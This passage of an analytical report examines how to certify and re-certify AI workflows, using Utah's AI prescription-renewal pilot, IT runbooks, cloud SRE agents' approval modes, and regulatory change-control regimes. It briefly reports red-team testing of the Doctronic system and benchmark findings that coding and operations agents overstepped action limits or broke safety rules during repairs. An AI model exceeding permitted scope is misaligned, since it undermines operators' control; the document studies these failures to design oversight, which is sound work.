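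The memo concedes that the comparison with emergency refills is imperfect, because a patient's history matters most in long-term illness. It relies instead on the drug list, which it says excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo itself says kidney tests are relevant, and this weakens the argument.

The office did propose tighter rules for some of the riskier drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the software would have to ask about bleeding, recent surgery and other medicines, and escalate if any answer caused concern. Patients would also need current lab results and regular physician visits. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets. The memo also called for Doctronic to delete a statement in its terms of service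 that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe and effective. The college, which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians, residents and students, argued that agreement rates "standing alone" do not establish safety. It wanted studies of whether the AI misses important problems or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A physician who has approved 100 good recommendations in a row may read the next one less carefully, so her agreement would be weaker evidence that the AI was right. The state could measure this by planting errors in the recommendations, as the clinic could with its pharmacist.

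According to the status page, third-party security testers found potential vulnerabilities when they deliberately tried to make Doctronic's system misbehave. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled drugs without authorisation. The second point is stronger, provided that the hard stops are written in code the AI can't override. The first covers only typical users, and someone who badly wants a drug on the list may not behave like one, although that person could also lie to a doctor.

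The objections changed how Utah supervises the pilots. The medical board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office, and the state launched its October pilots with outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The evaluators are to check companies' claims against their decision logs and test their safeguards, which would provide some of the independent evidence the college wanted.

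### Replacing the model under the agreement

The Doctronic contract identifies the company, the task, the steps and the drugs, but not the version of any AI model, and it has no clause about replacing a model. Doctronic must follow its proposal and needs the office's written approval to change it. But the proposal doesn't name a model, so the company could arguably install a different one without changing the proposal.

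The "Continuous System Optimization" section of the proposal says Doctronic plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly update its safety settings. These changes could help patients, but they could also mean that the second phase uses a different version from the one that handled the 250 prescriptions in the state's record of agreement. The contract doesn't require physicians to resume reviewing every renewal after an update.

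The office might notice a model change through the "technology assessments" Doctronic must include in its monthly reports, through any other relevant information it requests, or, if the update is bad, through a fall in the agreement rate. After the second phase, though, that rate would come from a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals. The state could close much of the gap with one sentence requiring notice and a new round of review whenever the model changes. Its slides for the medical board list oversight across "the full model lifecycle" as one idea for long-term regulation.

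Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026. The signed contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ says the office may grant up to two. The office must approve any extension, and its home page did not mention one for Doctronic on December 1. The pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare described it about seven months in.

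## Pre-approved procedures in IT operations

Utah is working out when software may renew a prescription without a physician approving it first. IT departments make a similar decision when they let software repair a server without involving an engineer. They have done this for much longer, mostly without AI, and have rules for approving a procedure once and then repeating it.

### Runbooks and how they became automated

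A runbook is a written procedure for a recurring task in IT operations. It lets an on-call engineer handle an unfamiliar fault by following steps written by a colleague who has fixed it before. At first, people typed the commands from the runbook themselves. Engineers later put the commands into scripts, and *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks* (2025) describes how tools such as Ansible use scripts to manage thousands of servers. Monitoring software can also start a script automatically when a measurement crosses a limit.

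Suppose an online shop's server records every visit in log files, which slowly fill the disk. Once the disk is full, the shop can't save new orders. A runbook for this fault might read as follows.

| Part | What the runbook states |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The disk has been more than 90% full for ten minutes |
| Preconditions | The server is on the approved list; no backup is running; last night's logs have reached the archive |
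| Steps | Compress logs more than 7 days old; if the disk is still more than 80% full, delete logs more than 30 days old that are also in the archive |
| Check of success | The disk is less than 80% full and the shop accepts a test order, both immediately and an hour later |
| Rollback | Copy the deleted logs back from the archive |
| Stop conditions | A command returns an error; the check of success fails; or the same server has needed this runbook twice in 24 hours. In each case, call the engineer |

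The rollback depends on the precondition about the archive, because a deleted file can be restored only from a copy. The procedure limits repeats because a disk that fills twice in a day probably has a faulty program writing to it, and repeated cleaning would hide the fault.

None of this requires AI. Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE* lists among Google's principles that automation that already works without AI does not need replacing. Google does use AI agents to improve its runbooks after incidents and to write new ones. A firm that did the same would have to decide who approves the new text.

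### Approving a type of change once

Many IT departments follow ITIL, a set of practices for managing IT services. ITIL defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect a service, according to AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*. Someone must assess and authorise a "normal" change before it goes ahead. A "standard" change is low-risk, well understood and fully documented, and the firm authorises that type of change once. The software company BMC explains that the firm does a full risk assessment only when it creates the procedure, or modifies it because of a business change or an incident.

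Pre-approving a runbook is a form of workflow certification inside a firm. The runbook defines the workflow, and a manager or committee approves it. If 50 disks fill up in a month, the firm needs one approval instead of 50. *Change Management*, a policy at Metro State, a US university, requires the change management team to review and approve the documented process behind every standard change. The university's *Change Enablement* page lists signs that control is failing, including unauthorised changes, frequent rollbacks and a high share of emergency changes.

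The approval can go out of date without anyone editing the runbook. If the shop's fraud team starts searching 60 days of logs on the server, the clean-up will delete files the team needs, and the firm will reassess the runbook only if someone notices the conflict.

### Choosing, filling in and composing

A firm could let an AI model choose among its approved runbooks. The steps would stay as approved, but the model would now decide when to run them, based on alarms and logs. The firm can limit the damage from a wrong choice by leaving the triggers and preconditions in code, so that the log clean-up won't start on a half-empty disk. It also has to measure how often the model chooses correctly, and a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a correct choice. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an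 invalid recovery action.

A model could also fill in a runbook's parameters, such as the server, the folder and the age of the files to delete. The original approval then covers only the values that the firm assessed. If the model enters the folder that holds customers' orders, an approved delete command will destroy the orders. Code can reject any folder that isn't on a list, but it can't tell when the model has picked a permitted folder on the wrong server. In Google's tests, its agent gets no credit for a vague suggestion to "rollback" and must name details such as the program and version, according to *AI in SRE* by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues.

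If the model composes new commands, the old approval doesn't apply, because nobody has assessed those commands. The firm must either approve each command or approve a set of permissions, as in Tuan and Sanyal's operational envelope. The permissions can be very wide. Microsoft states that its operations agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, and that it may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another.

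A firm can end up with this last arrangement without noticing. Microsoft lets customers upload a runbook, from which the agent creates its own execution plan. The managers approved the runbook, but the agent follows its plan, which may differ from the runbook wherever the runbook is vague. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which coding agents given incomplete operations instructions overstepped a limit on their actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

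### How cloud providers set approval

The large cloud companies now sell agents that investigate and repair faults. In 2025 Microsoft told users of its Azure SRE Agent that any action the agent took needed their approval. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. In an October 2025 update, Microsoft kept human approval as the default for changes to Azure resources, but said the agent could resolve incidents by itself if it followed a team's runbooks.

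Microsoft's current documentation describes two modes for each type of incident or scheduled task. In Review mode the agent proposes a change and waits for approval, and in Autonomous mode it acts and then reports. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in live systems but lists Autonomous as the default for new incident response plans. It advises customers to start with Review, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then automate the patterns they consistently approve.

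Following that advice is similar to creating a standard change, but the approval could rest on little evidence. A fault that occurs three times a week would produce only 12 proposals in four weeks. Even if an engineer approved all 12, the true share of bad proposals could be as high as 22%. The engineer would also be approving the agent's future reasoning about that fault, since the agent's steps can change from one incident to the next.

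Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has involved people more directly in each action. It used to advise customers to give its DevOps Agent read-only permissions. In June 2026 it created *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a set of permissions for changes that an operator has approved. The agent, now called Ops Agent, proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps for undoing the change, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve". AWS's guide, quoted in Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, describes the agent's permissions as an upper limit. Each session is limited further to the operation that the operator approved.

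Even an exact approval can become outdated. For example, an engineer may approve deleting some files at 3:00, and another program may start using them at 3:10. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) proposes tying each approval to an exact state of the system, giving it a time limit, and rechecking it immediately before the action takes effect.

Google has built a similar system for its own services. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe an agent called AI Operator, which investigates alarms and chooses a repair. It acts alone on minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations. It can't carry out any repair directly, so it sends a request to a separate control system, Actus. Actus does a dry run of the action, confirms that it relates to an open incident, and checks for conflicting actions in progress. If the risk looks high, Actus sends the request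 to an engineer, even if the agent could normally act alone. Engineers can also press a "Red Button" that pauses every agent.

Under this design, approval depends on conditions at the time. Taking a group of servers out of service may be safe at night but dangerous at peak traffic. Google's commercial agents may work differently. InfoQ (2026) reports that one for databases carries out repairs only after engineers approve them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run in thousands of incidents, but they give no failure rate for the repairs it makes alone.

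### Benchmark results

Public tests give some idea of how often such agents fail. In *ITBench*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) built 102 scenarios from IT work and found that agents resolved only 11.4% of the site reliability scenarios, though the models they tested are now old. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) took ITBench's early results as evidence that agents can look capable in demonstrations and that only tests of whole workflows can show whether they are competent.

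Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) is a newer version of ITBench with 59 tasks that test only diagnosis. The agent receives a saved snapshot of a failing system, with its alerts, logs and a map of its parts, and must name the parts that caused the failure. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero for that attempt. Otherwise its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so naming two true causes and one wrong part scores 67%. The best model scored 47% in May 2026. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6%. These scores aren't comparable with the 11.4% from the original ITBench, because agents there had to repair running systems.

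Incident-Arena, published in October 2026, tests repairs by AI agents. Fu and colleagues introduced faults into copies of working business software and gave each agent an hour to fix them while simulated customers kept using the system. A repair passed only if the service stayed healthy under continuing traffic, the fix still worked after a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and the agent changed nothing outside the permitted scope. Across 20 tasks, the best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time.

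The agents usually found a correct action quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of runs they carried out every action in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, for instance by fixing a setting and then raising it past its limit. More reasoning didn't clearly help. Among models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be chance, while the cost more than doubled.

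These tasks are deliberately hard, and an agent that could only choose among tested runbooks would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the results are a good reason to write a strict check of success. Google's AI Operator finishes its work if the alarm has cleared after a set wait, and many of the failed repairs in Incident-Arena would have passed a check like that. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also grades whether a repair lasts separately from whether it works at first. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system 17.9%.

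### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). CrowdStrike had released the update "as part of regular operations," according to its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). This is the best-known failure of a routine, pre-approved change, and it didn't involve an AI agent.

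CrowdStrike's protection software, the Falcon sensor, runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company updates it in two ways. New releases of the sensor go through stress tests, tests with deliberate faults, and certification under a Microsoft programme. Between releases, CrowdStrike sends out files of detection rules, which it classes as "configuration data", so that it can respond quickly to new attacks. An automatic validator checked each new set of rules, but CrowdStrike neither tested each set in the part of the sensor that would read it nor released it in stages.

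In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because every test rule had a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The first several sets of live rules also used wildcards there and caused no trouble. On July 19, a new rule required a specific value in field 21. The validator passed the rule because it was written as if the sensor supplied 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

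The Microsoft certification could not have caught this because its tests use the rule files current at the time of testing, and this rule came later. The earlier trouble-free updates were also weaker evidence than they seemed, since none of them had used the field that failed.

A pre-approval should therefore cover the range of behaviour that someone has tested, whatever the firm calls the change. In the shop's runbook, keeping logs for 40 days instead of 30 before deleting them is a small change within a tested procedure. Pointing the same command at a new folder also changes only one setting, but it could destroy data that the original assessment didn't cover. Adding a drug to the clinic's list means the model will receive messages about symptoms it may not have been tested on, even though the addition looks like a change to data.

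CrowdStrike now tests every field with specific values and tests every new set of rules. It also releases rules to successively larger groups of computers, pausing to look for problems, and lets customers choose when to receive them. Staged release gives some protection even against faults that testers didn't anticipate. If the first group had contained 10,000 computers and CrowdStrike had stopped there, the update would have crashed about 0.1% as many computers as it did.

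### Reversibility as a condition for automation

IT operations suit automation because mistakes often show up within minutes, engineers can undo many of them, and a firm can try a change on a few machines first. It makes sense to automate reversible actions before irreversible ones. Microsoft's Review mode does not follow this order. It requires approval before restarting a service but not before sending an email, which the sender cannot reliably recall.

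Undoing a change doesn't always undo its effects. Many of the failed repairs in Incident-Arena left behind duplicate or inconsistent records that the fault had created. The CrowdStrike update put computers into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, and a restarting computer may not stay on long enough to download a corrected file. About 99% of the sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the update. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that returning to an old version becomes riskier when AI speeds up programming, because undoing the dozens of changes that may have followed it could remove important bug fixes or security patches.

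Many regulated tasks lack fast feedback. A bank may wait years to learn that it approved a bad loan, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Similarly, an employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed. Other tasks lack a rollback. If a bank's agent hints to a customer that the bank has reported them for money laundering, it can't take the hint back.

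Prescribing has some of both problems. If the clinic's software gets 1% of its 1,000 monthly requests wrong and the harm takes three months to appear, it will make about 30 mistakes before anyone notices the first. Staged release is still possible, as in Utah's pilots, but a stage gives little protection against harm that appears after it ends. Doctronic could finish its second phase of 1,000 patients before a slow-developing side effect appeared in any of them.

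A clinic can make some decisions easier to reverse. It could hold each renewal for four hours before sending it to the pharmacy, so a pharmacist has time to cancel it. It could also renew for 30 days instead of 90, which would limit how long a patient keeps taking the wrong drug but triple the number of requests.

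## Rules for changes after approval

A four-hour hold gives a pharmacist time to cancel a bad renewal, but it doesn't help when the software has to change. The clinic's supplier will eventually retire the language model, a pharmacist will want to add a drug to the list, or someone will find a better prompt. Utah's contract with Doctronic has no clause about replacing a model, but regulators of medicines, welding and medical devices have rules for changes after approval. The strictest of these rules ban certain components, and the loosest let a company make changes that the regulator approved in advance.

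### Freezing the model

In July 2025 the EU proposed adding an annex on AI to its guide to good manufacturing practice for drugs. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, circulated the draft, *Annex 22*. It applies to models in critical uses, where an error could directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they don't keep learning in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always produce identical outputs. The draft therefore rules out generative AI and large language models for critical uses. In other uses, a qualified person must make sure that their outputs are suitable.

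A factory can still replace a static model with a new version. Suppose it uses a small image model to reject cracked vials. Before using the model, the factory places it, the surrounding system and the whole inspection process under change control. From then on, the factory must document every change to them, including a change in the vials, and either retest the model or fully justify not doing so. A retest needs a plan and pass marks that the factory has approved beforehand, and images that the model's developers have never had access to. The factory also records how many times it has used each set of test data, because a set that is reused repeatedly stops being an independent test.

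The pass mark must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. This rule is harder to apply when one model replaces another. If human inspectors missed 2% of cracked vials and the first model misses 0.5%, a successor that misses 1.5% would miss fewer than the inspectors but three times as many as the first model. The draft doesn't address this case.

The draft would not allow a supplier's language model for a critical use, so it would not allow replacing that model with its successor either. Determinism is useful because it lets an investigator reproduce a failure exactly. But it is much weaker than reliability, because a deterministic model could miss the same cough every time.

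The draft also requires measures to detect unauthorised changes to a tested model. A factory that keeps the model on its own computers can compute a short code from the model file's contents and compare it with the code from the day of the test. A clinic that uses a hosted model cannot make this check because it does not have the file.

The ban on language models may not survive. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that regulators had finished reviewing comments on the draft by April, and that many respondents did not want it to prohibit specific technologies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reports that industry representatives asked to be allowed to use language models in critical applications under "a robust risk-based framework". The agency then arranged a workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026. The questions to experts, listed in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*,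 include how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes and how a manufacturer can keep track of changes made by a cloud supplier. The annex is still a draft, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

### Essential variables in welding

Welding codes let a manufacturer change almost anything, but they list in advance the changes that void an approval. *Welding procedure*, from the British welding research organisation TWI, explains how approval works. The manufacturer drafts a specification that includes the material, welding process and thickness. A competent welder follows it to make a test piece. Testers examine the piece and break parts of it. If an examiner accepts the results, the examiner approves the record of the test, and the manufacturer writes its working instructions from that record.

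The welder needs a separate approval. He makes a test piece that represents the real work, and passing generally covers him for similar and easier joints. Under the European standard, his employer or an examiner can confirm every six months that he is still welding successfully within that range. One way to renew the approval is to take a new test every three years.

The details that matter most are the "essential variables". A change to one of them, outside its permitted range, voids the qualification until the manufacturer runs a new test. ASME (2019), the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, publishes separate lists for procedures and for welders. These entries are for ordinary manual arc welding with a coated rod:

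| Change | Procedure | Welder |
|---|---|---|
| Filler metal from a different group | Retest | Retest |
| Preheating reduced by more than 55°C | Retest | No retest |
| A new position, such as overhead | No retest | Retest |
| A different shape of groove | No retest | No retest |

Welding overhead takes more skill, but the same procedure still produces sound metal, so only the welder has to requalify. The groove is a nonessential variable, but the manufacturer must still record it in the specification and update the document when it changes.

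ASME also defines "supplementary" variables, such as the heat going into the weld, for welds that must resist sudden cracking. If one of these variables changes, the manufacturer makes one more test piece and tests only its toughness. The earlier strength results still count.

The clinic's workflow is like the welding procedure, and its language model is like the welder. A factory can hire a new welder without requalifying the procedure if the welder passes their own test. Under similar rules, the clinic could switch to a successor model after a performance test and keep its existing evidence that the code fetches the right record and blocks forbidden drugs.

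The comparison has limits, because welders learn to follow written specifications from many employers, whereas a developer may have spent months adjusting a prompt to suit one model. The clinic would have to test the new model with the actual prompts and pipeline. It also couldn't assume that a model that handles hard messages will handle easy ones.

Welding codes greatly reduce testing by grouping metals with similar properties. A manufacturer that qualifies a procedure on one steel may use it on others in the same group. A procedure qualified on an alloy outside ASME's groups covers only that alloy. Test results for a language model likewise apply only to that model for now, because no one has shown which models are similar enough to share results. A small change in version number is not evidence that two models are similar enough.

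Even in welding, deciding which changes belong on the list takes judgement. TWI's *A comparison of ISO 15614 Part 1 and ASME IX* compares the American ASME code with the 2012 edition of the international standard. The ASME code let a manufacturer preheat the metal 55°C less than in the test, while the international standard allowed no reduction. A change from manual to automatic welding voided a qualification under the international standard but not under the ASME code. The first such list for AI workflows will probably need revision.

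### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues have proposed an "autonomy certificate" for AI agents that comes close to treating every variable as essential. It would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. The five levels depend on the user's role. At the lowest, the user operates the agent and makes the plans. At the middle three, the user acts as a collaborator, a consultant or an approver. At the highest, the user can only watch and press an emergency stop.

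To get a certificate, the developer gives an independent body a working copy of the agent and a written case that it stays at or below a given level. The body then runs its own private tests. The certificate can lapse if, for example, the agent moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. It can also lapse if the agent gets a new tool that can alter a database, because this creates more situations where it should ask for approval. The proposal doesn't define the "minor" updates that would qualify for faster renewal, and a new version of a model might be anything from a small correction to a different system.

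A successor model could get a certificate under this scheme. The certificate would show how much the agent involves people, but the clinic needs to know how often it is right. A new model could keep the old one's level if it asked for help as often, even if it misread twice as many messages.

Better models may also cause trouble by raising an agent's level when its developer hasn't changed the design. Feng and colleagues suggest estimating that level by giving the agent more and more help until it reaches a pass mark, and an agent with a stronger model would need less help.

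### Comparing the old product with the new

Makers of biological drugs grow proteins in living cells, and moving to a larger tank may alter the protein slightly, so they can't promise that a changed process will yield an identical product. EMA's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products* (2005) is the European edition of ICH Q5E, a guideline from the international council in which regulators and drug companies agree on common requirements. Its standard is that the old and new products be "highly similar", and that existing knowledge be good enough to predict that any differences won't make the drug less safe or effective.

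The manufacturer first sets out the old and new processes side by side and works out how the change could foreseeably affect the product. It chooses its criteria before it compares the two. The comparison has five possible results.

| Result | What the drug maker does | A similar result at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Highly similar in adequate tests | Treats the products as comparable | Both models fill in the forms alike, including for pregnancies and new symptoms |
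| Highly similar, but the tests could miss differences that matter | Considers more tests, or studies in animals or people | The models agree on 1,000 requests, of which only two mention a pregnancy |
| Small differences that past experience shows to be harmless | Justifies them and treats the products as comparable | The new model writes "tabs" for "tablets", and the code accepts both |
| Small differences that might do harm | Considers studies in animals or people | The new model leaves out symptoms that the patient calls mild |
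| Large differences | Cannot treat the products as comparable | The new model suggests diagnoses instead of filling in the form |

A drug maker that changes its process can't rely only on the tests it uses to release each batch. Those tests were chosen to confirm routine quality, and they may all miss an impurity the new process introduces. The clinic would make the same mistake if it only reran its original test messages. They cover the old model's known weaknesses, and the new model may have others, such as adding a symptom the patient never mentioned.

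Comparing two models can take less work than testing one from scratch. Suppose the clinic runs last month's 1,000 requests through both, and the results differ on 40. Its pharmacists need to read only those 40 to find out which model makes more mistakes, because on the other 960 the models are either both right or both wrong. Say each model is right in six cases where the other is wrong, and the remaining 28 differ only in wording. The error rates are equal in this sample. With 12 cases where only one model is right, the standard error of the difference is √12/1,000, or about 0.35 percentage points, so the clinic can be 95% confident that the new model is less than about 0.6 points worse. If the old error rate was 1%, the new one could still be nearly 1.6%.

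The six new mistakes should also each be reviewed. They are negative flips, cases that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. If all six are missed pregnancies, the new model may be less safe than the old one even though both make the same number of mistakes.

Small losses can add up over several changes. If the clinic lets each new model be half a percentage point worse than the one before, six replacements could raise the error rate from 1% to 4% with every comparison passed. EMA's guideline tells manufacturers to look at historical data for this kind of drift. The clinic should likewise compare each successor with the model it first certified, or with that model's recorded results if the supplier has withdrawn it.

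If a change suggests a significant gain in safety or effectiveness, the old and new products may also fail the test of comparability. The regulator may still accept the change, but the company should consult it first. This makes sense for AI as well, because a model that detects far more symptoms than the old one will escalate far more patients, and the clinic may not have the staff to answer them.

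Comparability might also allow the clinic to adopt a successor from the same supplier. The guideline requires a direct comparison, which the clinic can make while both versions are available. But the guideline covers changes by a single manufacturer, who knows what it did to the process and can predict the likely effects. The clinic knows only that the supplier has released something new, so it would have to do more testing to compensate.

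### Agreeing on the tests in advance

ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), known as Q12, covers which changes a drug maker must report to its regulator after approval. The details necessary to assure quality are called "established conditions" and are legally binding. The regulator must approve high-risk changes to these conditions beforehand, while lower-risk changes require only a notification. The company records changes to other details in its own quality system, where inspectors may look at them later.

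A company that understands its process well may propose established conditions that mainly cover the results of a step rather than the settings that produce them. In the clinic, this would mean certifying a rate of missed symptoms and leaving the choice of model open. But ICH has in mind steps where instruments measure the relevant properties as the product is made, whereas only a person or another fallible model can check whether a form has left out a patient's cough.

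Q12 also lets a company agree on a change with the regulator before making it. The company first sends the regulator a protocol that describes the change, its risks, the tests and the pass marks. After the regulator approves the protocol, the company runs the tests and reports the results. If the tests pass, the company can make the change with a lighter or faster review than usual, and sometimes without waiting for further approval. Otherwise, it has to follow the ordinary process for changes. The company may reuse a protocol for the same type of change throughout the product's life, but it must first check that its original risk assessment still holds.

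ICH excludes any change that would need new studies of safety or effectiveness in people or animals. A successor model might qualify if tests on recorded requests were enough to judge it, but it would not qualify if the clinic could learn about the risk only by letting the model deal with patients.

### The FDA's change plans

The FDA's version for medical devices is the predetermined change control plan, or change plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The legal basis is section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which FDA staff outlined in a webinar. The agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) describes the plan's three parts in detail.

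The description of modifications lists a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It states whether the manufacturer or the software will make each change, when, and on which devices. In general, a change must keep the device within its intended use.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will obtain its data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update to users. It also sets pass marks, and the manufacturer agrees not to make a change that fails them. The final guidance softened this rule slightly, so that only an "unresolvable" failure stops a change and a manufacturer may fix a problem and test again. The manufacturer should use new test cases each time, for the same reason that Utah's companies should not get unlimited attempts at a benchmark.

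The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then the effect of one change on another, and finally the combined effect of all the changes.

According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), a manufacturer with an FDA-authorised plan can make a change without a new submission if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer carries it out exactly as the protocol specifies. The manufacturer then documents the change. A change that doesn't meet both conditions falls under the FDA's ordinary rules and usually needs a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from its plan without permission may be selling an illegal device.

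Suppose the FDA has cleared software that flags fractures in scans from two makers' CT scanners. Its plan lets the company add a third maker's scanners after a test on 300 scans, in which the software must find at least 95% of fractures. If the retrained software finds 97%, the company can release it. If the company tests only 100 scans, the plan doesn't cover the release, however good the result. The plan also doesn't apply if the software has learned to recommend surgery, because that is a new use.

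Most makers of AI devices don't have such a plan. In a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Patryk Dabek and colleagues called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

No authorised change plan is publicly known to cover replacing a supplier's language model with its successor. One could exist, because public records contain little information about which devices use such models. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* quotes the agency as still planning to "explore methods to identify and tag" devices built on foundation models. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper leaves open how manufacturers should handle a supplier's updates. According to Innolitics, the paper would have a manufacturer retest a modified device on the same capabilities, possibly under a change plan.

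The guidance would be awkward to apply to such an update. The clinic's software company can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet, and it has no control over the training data or the retraining. It could only describe the replacement ("the same supplier's next general release, with the prompts, form and code unchanged") and rely entirely on the tests. Even that description may be too narrow, because a new model often needs a new prompt. The new model might fail with the old prompt, and the old model with the new prompt, even if the new model and prompt work well together. Assessing one change at a time would then lead to both being rejected.

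A promise not to install a model that fails also depends on the old model still being available. If the supplier has announced its shutdown date, the plan needs a fallback, such as sending every request to a pharmacist until another model passes.

### Planned changes under the AI Act

Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. For high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

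A supplier's new language model doesn't fit this exception well because it is not a system that continues to learn. The Act's general definition is more helpful, since it counts a modification as substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A provider could argue that a replacement it had planned and documented, with tests and pass marks, falls outside that definition. The argument is plausible, but a plan consisting only of "we may use newer models" would give it little support.

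The EU's rule is looser than the FDA's in one important way, because no outsider would have approved the planned change when providers assess their own systems.

### Essential variables for the clinic

The clinic can combine these approaches by listing its essential variables and agreeing on the retest for each one when it first applies for a certificate. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Variable | Change | Retest |
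|---|---|---|
| Language model | A new version, supplier or fallback model | 300 fresh requests that pharmacists decide separately; 300 messages that mention a pregnancy; last month's requests run through both models; then pharmacists approve the first 250 renewals |
| Prompts and settings | Any edit | The same tests for the step that uses the prompt, on messages that nobody saw while editing it |
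| Form | A new, removed or renamed field | Made-up forms to test the code, then 300 fresh requests |
| Checks and limits in the code | Any edit | Made-up records for every branch; if the limit is looser, also 300 requests of the kind it newly lets through |
| Drug list | A new drug | Messages about its side effects and about drugs with similar names; then pharmacists approve its first 100 renewals |
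| Patient records | A new source or format | Checks that the code fetches the right patient, drug, dose and dates |
| Patients and requests | A new language, age group, site or way of sending messages | 300 requests from the new group, with pharmacists approving every renewal in the meantime |
| Human review | Fewer checks, or a new team | Planted errors, to count how many the reviewers catch |
| Permissions | A new tool or action | A new application for a certificate |

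Some of these rules should apply in only one direction, like ASME's limit on preheating, which restricts a decrease but not an increase. Raising the limit of eight regular drugs to ten lets in patients of a kind the tests didn't cover. Lowering it to six, or removing a drug from the list, needs only a test of the code and a check that clinicians can handle the extra escalations. Details such as the website's colours or the name of the pharmacist's deputy are nonessential, and the clinic only needs to record changes to them.

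A change in permissions is the only kind of change that cannot be approved by rerunning the existing tests, because the certificate describes what the workflow may do. If the software were allowed to alter doses, the clinic would need a different specification and different tests.

Of the changes the clinic can't avoid, replacing the model takes the most pharmacist time. At five minutes a case, pharmacists would spend 25 hours on the 300 fresh requests, about three on 40 disagreements between the models, and another 21 on the first 250 renewals. Code can check the answers to the pregnancy messages, since the right answer is always to escalate. Three replacements a year would therefore take about 150 hours. Deciding all 12,000 requests by hand would take 1,000 hours, so the software would still save time even with these retests. The clinic could collect 300 fresh requests in nine days. If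 its supplier gives two months' notice, the clinic has time to test a successor, and perhaps a second candidate if the first one fails.

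## When the model inside is replaced

A clinic that has to change models before a shutdown date needs some idea of how the change might affect its workflow. In 2026, several research groups measured this by replacing only the model inside a workflow. Some upgrades raised the average score and others lowered it. Even where the average improved, the new model got some cases wrong that the old one had handled well. A certificate for the workflow therefore keeps part of its value after an upgrade, but the clinic has to measure the workflow's success rate again.

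### Why a better model can make a workflow worse

Developers usually adjust a prompt until it works well with one model, so the prompt compensates for that model's tendencies. If the clinic's old model tended to skip mild symptoms, someone may have added "list every symptom, however minor" to the prompt. A new model that was already thorough might then list a stubbed toe, and the code would send the request to a clinician.

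The same thing happens to an agent's harness, meaning the code, prompts and tools around the model. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) found that a harness optimised for one model comes to depend on how that model plans and acts. In *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that help with scientific research, most specialised agents did worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models, while a simple general-purpose agent did much better. This may be because OpenAI had tuned GPT-5 for that common type of agent.

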